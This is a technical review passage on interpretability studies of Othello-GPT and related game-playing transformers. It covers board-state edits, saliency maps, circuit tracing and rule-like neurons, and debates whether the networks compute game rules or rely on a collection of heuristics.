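This shows that the model uses information about where pieces stand, but it is a weaker test of the rules than the Othello benchmark because most of the other pieces' moves stay legal when one piece disappears. A model that stopped choosing the erased piece and divided its probability among the others in the same proportions as before would put about 99% on legal moves, without working out any new ones. In Othello, flipping a disc can make new moves legal, so a network has to add moves to its predictions as well as remove them.

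One example in the same study is a stricter test. After White plays e2e4 and Black replies d7d5, the model gives 75.8% of its probability to the white pawn on e4, which can capture on d5. Davis and colleagues edited two black pawns on the model's internal board so that one stood on e5, directly in front of the white pawn, and d5 was empty. The pawn on e4 was still there but had no legal move, and its probability fell almost to zero. The model gave 76% to the pawn on d2 instead. The edited board matches the position after e2e4 e7e5, where most players bring out a knight, so the model wasn't simply recalling the usual human reply.

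Several findings limit how far these edits can go:

- Davis and colleagues tested positions from the opening and middle of the game, so their scores do not cover long games or unusual endings.
- Edits based on sparse autoencoders scored only slightly above the 41% obtained without an edit. The features that an autoencoder finds on its own need not correspond to single pieces on single squares.
- Copying activations from a few moves later in the same game also worked poorly. The model put only 62% of its probability on moves that were legal on the later board.
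- *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* reports that edits to a chess model must become weaker as the game gets longer, following a negative exponential, or the output stops making sense.

The model's training games include players of widely varying skill, so they probably contain more bad moves than Othello's championship games do. The model also trained on hundreds of times as many games. Successful edits in this model make it plausible that edits would work in the championship model, but confirming that would require testing them there.

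### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues did edit the championship model to see which discs influence its predictions. They took the move that the network considered most probable, changed one disc at a time, and recorded how much the move's probability fell:

```
saliency of a square = probability before the edit − probability after the edit
```

A latent saliency map colours each square by this number, after subtracting the average for the board. For a network that computes the flanking rule, the map should highlight the discs that make the move legal. In the first position of the a1 pair, where White has discs on b1 and c1 and Black has one on d1, three edits to the top edge give:

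| Edit | b1, c1 and d1 after the edit | Is a1 legal for Black? |
|---|---|---|
| b1 becomes black | ● ○ ● | No |
| c1 becomes black | ○ ● ● | Yes |
| d1 becomes white | ○ ○ ○ | No |

The map should therefore highlight b1 and d1 but not c1, even though a move to a1 would flip both white discs. Li and colleagues saw this in their maps, where only the first of several enclosed discs stood out. The method also misses discs when a move encloses two separate lines, because the move stays legal if only one line is broken. So the network may still use a disc whose square is blank on the map.

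In the maps for the synthetic Othello-GPT model, the squares that make the move legal stand out, and nearly all the others have low values. In the championship model's maps, those squares usually have high values too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert moves depend on the whole board. In their caption, they go further and write that the model learns to make good moves "rather than learning rules".

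The maps do not support that contrast. A network could compute the legal moves and then choose a good one, in which case its map would highlight both kinds of disc. Here is an invented example in which both networks know the rules perfectly. The synthetic model gives a1 a probability of 0.10 in a position with ten legal moves, while the championship model gives it 0.90 because a1 is the best of the ten:

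| Invented example | Synthetic model: fall in a1's probability | Championship model: fall in a1's probability |
|---|---|---|
| d1 changes and a1 becomes illegal | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A distant disc changes and a better move becomes legal | 0.01 | 0.80 |

In the synthetic model, the new move gets only an equal share of the probability, so the distant disc barely shows on the map. In the championship model, the same disc looks almost as important as d1. A preference for good moves is therefore enough to produce this difference between the maps.

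Spurious cues could also cause the network's predictions to change when its internal board is edited. Suppose that experts often take a1 soon after a certain sequence of moves on the other side of the board, and that this sequence usually leaves a black disc on g6. The network might learn to predict a1 from that disc, although g6 lies on none of the three lines that run into a1. Changing g6 on the internal board would then lower a1's probability, whether the network had learned that the disc affects the value of the corner or only that the two often occur together.

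Some of the extra squares on the saliency map may reflect imprecise edits. The nonlinear probe misreads about six squares per board in the championship model, and Baldwin's example shows that an edit to one disc can change its neighbours. A saliency map measures how much the probability of a legal move changes, which alone cannot distinguish strategy from spurious cues.

### An edit that could separate strategy from spurious cues

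Strategy should affect a move's probability only while the move is legal. A researcher could therefore edit d1 and g6 together in the championship model, choosing positions in which a1's legality depends only on d1:

| Edit to the championship model | If it combines rules with strategy | If it relies on spurious cues |
|---|---|---|
| d1 turns white, making a1 illegal | a1 falls to the level of other illegal moves | a1 stays well above that level |
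| g6 changes while a1 is legal | a1 may rise or fall | a1 may rise or fall |
| g6 changes while a1 is illegal | a1 stays at the level of other illegal moves | a1 may rise or fall |

The saliency maps correspond to the second row, where the result is consistent with both explanations. The third row distinguishes between them, because a cue such as g6 could make an illegal move more probable even though no strategic reason can justify it.

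The result might lie in between, with the championship model responding strongly to d1 but still giving a1 some extra probability when g6 is black. The comparison should therefore cover many positions and measure the ratio of a1's probability to that of other illegal moves.

The test would also need checks on the edit. Changing c1 should leave a1 legal, and a random change of the same size should have little effect. The researcher could compare each edited position with a real game that reaches the board with d1 white. If the network predicts a1 after the edit but not in the real game, the edit has probably failed. If it predicts a1 in both, a shortcut is a better explanation, although the network may instead have misread a disc.

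Baldwin's corner-biased network is the closest existing example, because its training games contain a known preference. In the one case shown, Baldwin flipped a disc on C2 from black to white. Both before and after the edit, the log probabilities fell into three groups: illegal moves, ordinary legal moves and the preferred move. The legal moves changed to match the edited board and the preference for the top left corner remained, as expected of a network that combines the rules with a learned preference.

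Editing the preference was much less successful. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, but a similar probe reached 93% on a network trained without a preference, because players' discs gather in the corner they favour. When Baldwin changed the preference from one corner to another, the network's first choice sometimes changed, but the old favourite kept more probability than the other legal moves. Some of these edits also disrupted the internal board. A stronger edit gave all moves similar probabilities, legal or not. The preference and the board share some activations, or at least the probe cannot separate them. The championship model may pose the same problem.

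### Changing the rules instead of the board

A different approach keeps the style of play fixed and varies the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks with Othello-GPT's architecture on random games from standard Othello, which they call Classic, and from three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip, so the result differs from Classic when a line encloses three or more discs.
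- In DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own colour, and enclosed discs disappear instead of flipping.
- In Iago, which has no connection with the early Othello program, the rules are the same as in Classic but a random scramble determines which token stands for which square.

Some networks trained on 20 million games of one kind, and others on a mixture of two kinds, with 20 million games of each. The networks trained on a mixture receive no label for the game, so they have to infer the rules from the moves. All the networks came close to the best possible predictions.

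Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the two games in each mixed network and measured the cosine similarity between the directions that the probes used for the same square and state, with 1 for an exact match. The researchers then rotated one whole set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible:

| Probes compared | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
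|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled control | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The control matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions can make even unrelated directions look fairly similar. The real probes still match much better.

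To check that the network used these directions, the researchers edited the board for one game with the probe trained on the other. For the games with altered rules, these edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even between Classic and DelFlank. For Iago, they used a single rotation of the activations. When they gave the mixed network a Classic game and applied the rotation after any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost as well as in a real Iago game. Without the rotation, it scored about −2.9 on Iago moves, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is a blind guess.

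The Iago result does not rule out mimicry, because scrambling the tokens changes their names but preserves every statistical pattern in the moves. If corner moves are common at move 30 in Classic, the corresponding tokens are equally common at move 30 in Iago. A network that had learned only these patterns could also have learned two matching sets of them. The experiment shows that the representation does not depend on particular tokens, but it does not show that the representation depends on the rules.

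The comparison with NoMidFlip is more informative because the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. For such lists, Chawla and colleagues took the total probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, and measured the share that went to moves legal in Classic. Without an edit, the share was 0.48. Editing a few components in the fourth and fifth layers toward Classic raised it to 0.68, and editing them toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. The network had therefore learned two ways of turning the same moves into predictions, and the edit could select between them.

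Move frequencies still affect what the network represents. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19 would still be legal in Classic at move 10, and fewer than one would be after move 12. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. An edit to the second layer raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. The network had largely stopped representing the DelFlank board on these sequences, which DelFlank's rules allow but its training games almost never contain.

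Something similar could happen with expert play, where the rules permit many positions that the training games almost never contain. *MetaOthello* doesn't test this directly, because all its games consist of random moves. An adaptation of its design could train one network on a mixture of expert and random games under the same rules. If edits with a probe trained on the random games also worked in the expert games, the network would be using a shared board for both. The a1 edit could then show whether its predictions in expert games followed the flanking rule.

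## Evidence from single neurons and circuits

Edits to the synthetic model's internal board change its predictions as the rules require, so the network uses disc colours. But the edits don't show how it works out those colours from a list of moves or turns them into legal moves. It might apply the flanking rule, or add up many rough guesses whose errors mostly cancel out. Researchers trace circuits to find out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of a network's computation, made up of units such as neurons, that underlies its behaviour on a specific task.

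*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) is probably the first detailed account of how the synthetic model uses the moves played so far to work out which moves are legal, although a circuit study of Othello-GPT by He et al. appeared earlier that year. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network combines many separate rules, each limited to a small part of the board, but they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them.

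The layers are numbered from 0 to 7, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in the MLP of layer 1, the network's second layer. Each MLP has 2,048 neurons. Letters stand for rows, as in Li and colleagues' notation, so B4 is directly below A4.

### Filled squares and disc colours

Each of the 60 playable squares has one neuron in layer 0 of the network that fires when a player has just moved there, and its output marks the square as filled. One attention head in the same layer marks the square played one move ago, and another marks the square played two moves ago. Lin and colleagues observed this mechanism in 50 games. They suspected that other heads handle older moves in the same way but did not check.

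Colours are harder, because a disc can change colour many times. A research note from the project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one case in detail. Early in a game, a player moves to A4, at the top edge of the board. After layer 0, the linear probe gives C4 about equal chances of belonging to either player. After layer 1, it correctly assigns C4 to the player who has just moved. Much of the change comes from L1N421, which appears to follow this rule:

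```
if    a player has just moved to A4
and   B4 is filled
and   C4 is filled
then  mark B4, C4 and D4 as discs of the player who moved to A4
```

The next player sees these as the opponent's discs. The rule makes sense if the move encloses discs in the column below A4, but a move to A4 can also be legal because of a line along row A or a diagonal. Here are two invented examples in which Black has just moved to A4:

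| Square | The move encloses discs in the column | The move encloses discs only along row A |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | White disc turns black | White disc stays white |
| C4 | White disc turns black | White disc stays white |
| D4 | Black | White |
| E4 | Any state | Empty |
| L1N421 | Fires, correctly | Fires, incorrectly |

The neuron fires in both cases because it checks whether B4 and C4 are filled, not what colour they are. In the 50 games, it behaved as follows:

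| State of B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both belong to the player who moved | 37 | Fires, correctly |
| At least one is empty | 6 | Stays off, correctly |
| Both are filled, but at least one belongs to the other player | 7 | Fires, incorrectly |

Later computation corrected all seven errors. In the note, a colour counts as settled when the probe gives it a probability above 80%. By that standard, the network had the right colours by layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four games and layer 4 in two.

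The check on B4 works through a double negative. If B4 appears earlier in the move list, three attention heads in layer 0 send a strong negative signal that stops another neuron, L0N377, from firing. If B4 is still empty, L0N377 fires without this signal and suppresses L1N421. A similar mechanism presumably exists for C4, but the note does not identify it.

This circuit accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change in the original example, by the note's estimate. L1N421 contributes about 37% of the change, and the move to A4 accounts for about 60% of that neuron's activation. Much of the remaining change comes from two other neurons that push several squares below A4 towards the same colour.

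Cao and colleagues describe the work as finding a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs. This description makes the neuron sound more exact than it is. Every legal move flanks something, but L1N421's activation doesn't depend on whether the move flanks the discs below A4. It needs only the move list, like the shortcut "late in the game, if b1 is taken, predict a1".

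An unreliable rule in an early layer need not lead to an illegal prediction, because a set of fallible rules could together produce a very accurate board. When L1N421 fires, it is right about B4 and C4 in 37 cases out of 44, which is odds of about 5 to 1. If three independent rules of this quality gave the same answer, and nothing else favoured either colour, the odds would multiply to about 148 to 1, or 99.3%. Real rules share some of their inputs, so their errors will often coincide and the gain will be smaller.

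### How attention corrects the board

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) suggests that attention helps with these corrections by copying colours from earlier moves. The result resembles a weighted average of a disc's recent colours, with more weight on recent moves and moves that flipped the disc.

In one example, the network's early layers represented the disc on D3 as white at move 18, although it had turned black at move 16. At move 19, attention brought in the information from move 16 and changed the represented colour to black. The MLP in the same layer then correctly changed it back to white, because move 19 enclosed the disc.

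To measure how much of the attention layers' behaviour this circuit explains, Maar removed everything from the residual stream except its average and the directions for disc colours and flips. Across 64,000 games, the attention output still gave the same colour as the original for 81.8% of filled squares. Agreement reached 97% for some layers, squares and stages of the game. Maar therefore calls the circuit a rough approximation of what the attention layers do.

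The idea that later rules correct earlier ones helps to explain why the board representation keeps changing between layers. Lin and colleagues saw the probabilities for individual squares rise and fall repeatedly in layers 0 to 4.

### A failed test of rule-like neurons

Maar also tested whether individual neurons apply exact rules for flipping discs. Neuron L1N1411 looked like a good example because its weights suggested that it fires when a player moves to one of several squares on a diagonal and encloses discs between that square and C2.

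Maar defined many rules of this kind. Each rule specifies the disc at the far end of the line, the direction of the line and the number of enclosed discs, from one to six. A neuron counted as following a rule if, across 10,000 games, its activation averaged at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the selected neurons computed the flips, a probe should still have found the same flips as in the unedited network. As a baseline, Maar replaced every neuron's activation with its average. Keeping the selected neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as relevant that much of the network remained intact.

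Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons implement interpretable rules. The test covered a narrow set of rules and used a loose definition of a match. Maar thoroughly checked the code on only one example and mentions a possible bug.

Even a flawless version of this test would mainly be evidence against a simple division of labour, in which each flip depends on a few neurons and the rest don't matter. If the network reaches the right colours by combining many fallible rules, removing most of them should cause errors. L1N421 would not have been in Maar's set of rules either, since it ignores the colours of the discs it marks. The failed test is therefore compatible with a bag of heuristics, but it gives good reason not to generalise from a few easily interpreted neurons to the network's whole computation of the board.

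### Neurons that recognise legal lines

The evidence for exact rules is stronger in the later layers, where the network computes legal moves from the board. Lin and colleagues define a board pattern as an arrangement of discs on a line that makes a move legal under the flanking rule. The corner square a1 has 18 board patterns, because three lines run into it and a move there can flank between one and six discs on each.

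They count 1,036 patterns in total, with 15 to 18 for each square. These figures don't quite agree. A count over the whole board does give 1,036, but 76 of those patterns belong to the four centre squares, which are never empty, so only the other 960 can make a move legal.

Lin and colleagues then checked whether neurons fire when particular patterns are present. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines two measures:

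```
precision = of the positions where the neuron is on, the share with a matching pattern
recall    = of the positions with a matching pattern, the share where the neuron is on
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a neuron's patterns occur in 1,000 positions. If it fires in 990 of them and in 30 others, its precision is 0.971, its recall is 0.990 and its F1 is 0.980. Requiring an F1 above 0.99 is strict because it allows only about two mistakes for every 100 correct activations.

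Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons passed this test, each matching a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6, these neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. Requiring only an F1 above 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%, although a neuron at that threshold can make about 22 mistakes for every 100 correct activations. If these percentages are out of the total of 1,036 patterns, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur.

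A pattern neuron with a high score is much closer to the flanking rule than L1N421 is. In the two positions that differ only in the colour of d1, a neuron for the pattern "a1 empty, b1 and c1 white, d1 black" should switch off when d1 is white. But the scores come from random games, and a neuron could score 0.99 while ignoring a condition that almost always holds in those games. A stricter test would use pairs of positions that differ only in that condition.

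To check whether the network uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues ablated them, switching off their normal contribution, in games that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, ablating a neuron lowered the probability of the move it supports by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised the probability of each other square by 0.03 points. With ten legal moves, each move starts at about 10%, so one neuron has a noticeable but limited effect, and several neurons probably support each move.

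Pattern neurons in the last layer instead seem to lower the probability of legal moves, since ablating one raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points. Lin and colleagues think this comes from training on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Without this suppression, a move that is legal along three lines might get three times the support of a move that is legal along one. In expert games, legal moves are not equally likely, so the last layer of the championship model may work quite differently.

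Maar also found that the final MLP still predicted legal moves well when its input contained only the outputs of layer 0 and the last attention layer. The top-1 error rate rose from 0.007% to 0.061% over 1,024 games. Pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 therefore don't need to affect the final prediction directly, at least for the most probable move. Much of what they compute may reach it through the last attention layer instead.

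### Clock neurons

Some neurons respond mainly to the move number and much less to which moves were played. Lin and colleagues call them clock neurons and give neuron 18 in layer 0 as an example. These neurons seem to get the move number from the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence.

Lin and colleagues suggest that clock neurons raise or lower the probability of certain squares depending on the stage of the game. Edge and corner moves are rarely legal early on and are legal more often later, except perhaps in the last few moves, when most of the board is full. A network that raised the probability of these squares late in the game would often be right without using any information about the discs.

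This is the closest known mechanism to the edge-and-corner heuristic that people suspect in the championship model. But Lin and colleagues found it in a network trained on random games, so experts' preference for corners cannot explain it. The pattern comes from how discs spread outwards from the centre in legal play.

They also did not show how the network uses its clock neurons. A network could need the move number for reasons unrelated to corners, since it indicates how many squares are filled and, unless someone has passed, whose turn it is. A direct test would replace the clock neurons' activations early in a game with their usual values from move 45. If the network uses these neurons to favour edges and corners, illegal moves on those squares should become more probable relative to illegal moves elsewhere.

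Even if they did, the effect in ordinary games must be small. The synthetic model's most probable move is illegal only 0.01% of the time, so a general preference for late corners can rarely outweigh the evidence from the discs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may be rare cases that the network's heuristics handle badly, but they did not examine those errors.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

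Lin and colleagues started with patterns and looked for neurons that matched. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the earlier study, searched automatically for conditions that predict the activations of given neurons.

Singh and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort positions using yes-or-no questions, on 6,000 games. The questions could cover the state of each square, which move came last and which discs it flipped. Each tree used at most four questions in a row, then predicted the average activation for positions with the same answers. The researchers converted the paths that led to high activations into readable conditions. For example, a neuron might fire when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opposing disc and E2 holds one of the player's own (columns run from 0 to 7).

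They scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in the neuron's activation that it explains:

```
R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the tree) / (sum of squared errors of always guessing the average)
```

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7. The other neurons may take part in more distributed calculations or depend on conditions that the trees could not express. A line that encloses three discs requires five conditions: an empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own. Of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal, 428 enclose at least three discs, so no single path through the tree can test all the conditions for any of them. Long lines are less common in play than short ones, which reduces how much this limitation lowers the scores.

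A neuron with a high R² has a simple firing condition, but that condition may still be an unreliable guide to the rules of the game. For example, a decision tree needs only three questions to describe the rule for A4, B4 and C4, yet that rule marks the wrong colours in some games. Whether a tree describes an exact check or a guess depends on what the neuron's output does when the condition holds.

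Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, one layer after another. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees' simple conditions therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

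In a more specific test, they chose two short patterns for each of the 60 squares, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern and measured the effect on positions where that pattern made the move legal. As a control, they measured the effect of switching off the same neurons where only the other pattern was present. The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the middle four-by-four block:

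| Effect on the legal move | Positions with the matching pattern | Control positions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The abstract reports an effect roughly five to ten times stronger in matching positions than in control positions. This fits the stricter measures in the table, but the average fall in probability is only twice as large. Including the 12 squares next to the centre weakens the result. Across all 60 squares, the probability falls below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of matching positions and 1.5% of control positions.

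The difference between the columns is good evidence that some neurons respond to a particular line rather than to a favoured square. A neuron that supported a move because it was common at that stage should matter about equally in both columns. But in nearly two-thirds of the matching positions, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability after the ablation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network must also predict these moves in ways their trees do not capture.

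### Heuristic or algorithm?

The title of the study by Lin and colleagues suggests that a bag of heuristics is less than an algorithm. One commenter objected that fast parallel calculations, such as those in a circuit that adds two numbers, often look like a collection of unrelated checks.

People usually add from right to left and carry a digit when necessary, so a long sum takes many steps. A circuit can compute all the carries at once if it has enough parts. In binary, where each digit is 0 or 1, the carry into column 3 depends on three checks, with the columns numbered from 0 on the right:

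```
carry into column 3 =
     both digits in column 2 are 1
  OR both digits in column 1 are 1, and at least one in column 2
  OR both digits in column 0 are 1, and at least one in each of columns 1 and 2
```

Nothing in the circuit works through the sum in order, but the answer is always right. The flanking rule has the same form. If a1 is empty and Black is to move, the top edge makes a1 legal under these conditions:

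```
a1 is legal along the top edge =
     b1 is white and c1 is black
  OR b1 and c1 are white, and d1 is black
  OR b1, c1 and d1 are white, and e1 is black
  OR … up to six white discs
```

A network with an exact neuron for each of the 960 patterns would apply the flanking rule completely, even though no single neuron contained the rule. The commenter proposed a useful standard from circuit theory, under which a set of checks may amount to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. The patterns have such a description: "every empty square, every direction, every possible length." By this standard, accurate pattern neurons are evidence for rule-based computation.

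The objection works less well for the early layers. The rule for A4 gives wrong answers in some legal games, and Lin and colleagues found that it doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. These are examples of the different kinds of check:

| Check | Always right? |
|---|---|
| a1 is empty, b1 is white and c1 is black, so a1 is legal for Black | Yes |
| No disc touches a1, so a1 is illegal | Yes |
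| A disc touches a1, so a1 is legal | No |
| A player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, so those two discs belong to that player | No, wrong 7 times out of 44 |
| The game is nearly over, so an empty corner is legal | No |

The distinction depends on both the fact and how the network uses it. The network can safely rule out a1 when no disc touches it, but a neighboring disc is a poor reason to predict a1. Lin and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, illegal squares next to a disc tend to get higher scores than other illegal squares. The network seems to use adjacency partly as a guess before later layers remove the errors.

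Another commenter argued that guessing may be hard for the network to avoid. Which discs a move flips depends on their colours before the move, and those colours depend on earlier flips. Since a transformer can't replay the game move by move, its earlier layers have to work with partly computed boards. Approximating the colours and then correcting them may therefore be close to the best method available in eight layers.

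This is a plausible explanation of why the heuristics exist, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that even a model with one layer and one attention head can play Othello. Lin and colleagues worry that Othello-GPT may be so large for its task that it can memorise many heuristics, where a smaller network would have to learn something more general. Circuit studies of networks of different sizes could test this. *othello gpt 1* (2025) studies an attention head in a network with 6 million parameters, but that network plays on a smaller six-by-six board.

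Even if we knew every neuron's rule, we might still not understand what the network as a whole computes. A commenter on *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a post that extends the idea to language models, pointed out that a computer is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand. The post's author replied that automated tools should help and that researchers may rarely need to understand many heuristics at once. L1N421 is a small example of the problem, because its rule is easy to state but its effect on a prediction depends on what the later layers correct.

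*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) takes a position between the two sides. It describes Othello-GPT as a network that has an internal model of the board but also relies on various brittle heuristics, so the board model only partly explains its predictions. This description fits the neuron studies well. For the question of mimicry, whether the word "algorithm" applies matters less than which guesses still affect the final prediction and which games the network learned them from.

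### The missing study of expert games

No one seems to have published a circuit study of the championship model. Lin and colleagues, Maar, and Singh and colleagues all studied networks trained on random games. Cao and colleagues mention the championship model in their review of earlier work, but only for its failures on the move-order and detour tests.

Two studies analyze the inner workings of chess networks, but neither examines how a network trained on expert move lists distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks down all the layers of a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero into simpler features and checks some of them against chess concepts. That network receives the board as input and learned from games the program played against itself. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a similar method to only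 two layers of Maia-3, which predicts human moves.

Researchers could apply the existing methods for Othello to the championship model. It might have poor pattern neurons for the moves that experts avoid. The X-square b2 has 15 patterns and the corner a1 has 18, so researchers could compare how well neurons recognise each set. A network trained on the same number of random games could serve as a control.

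Switching off the clock neurons would test the suspected corner habit more directly. If this removed many of the championship model's illegal corner predictions but few of its other errors, the model would be predicting corners partly because of the stage of the game. If the errors remained, the researcher could look for the neurons that support each illegal move and check whether they respond to a misread disc, an incomplete pattern or a familiar sequence of moves.
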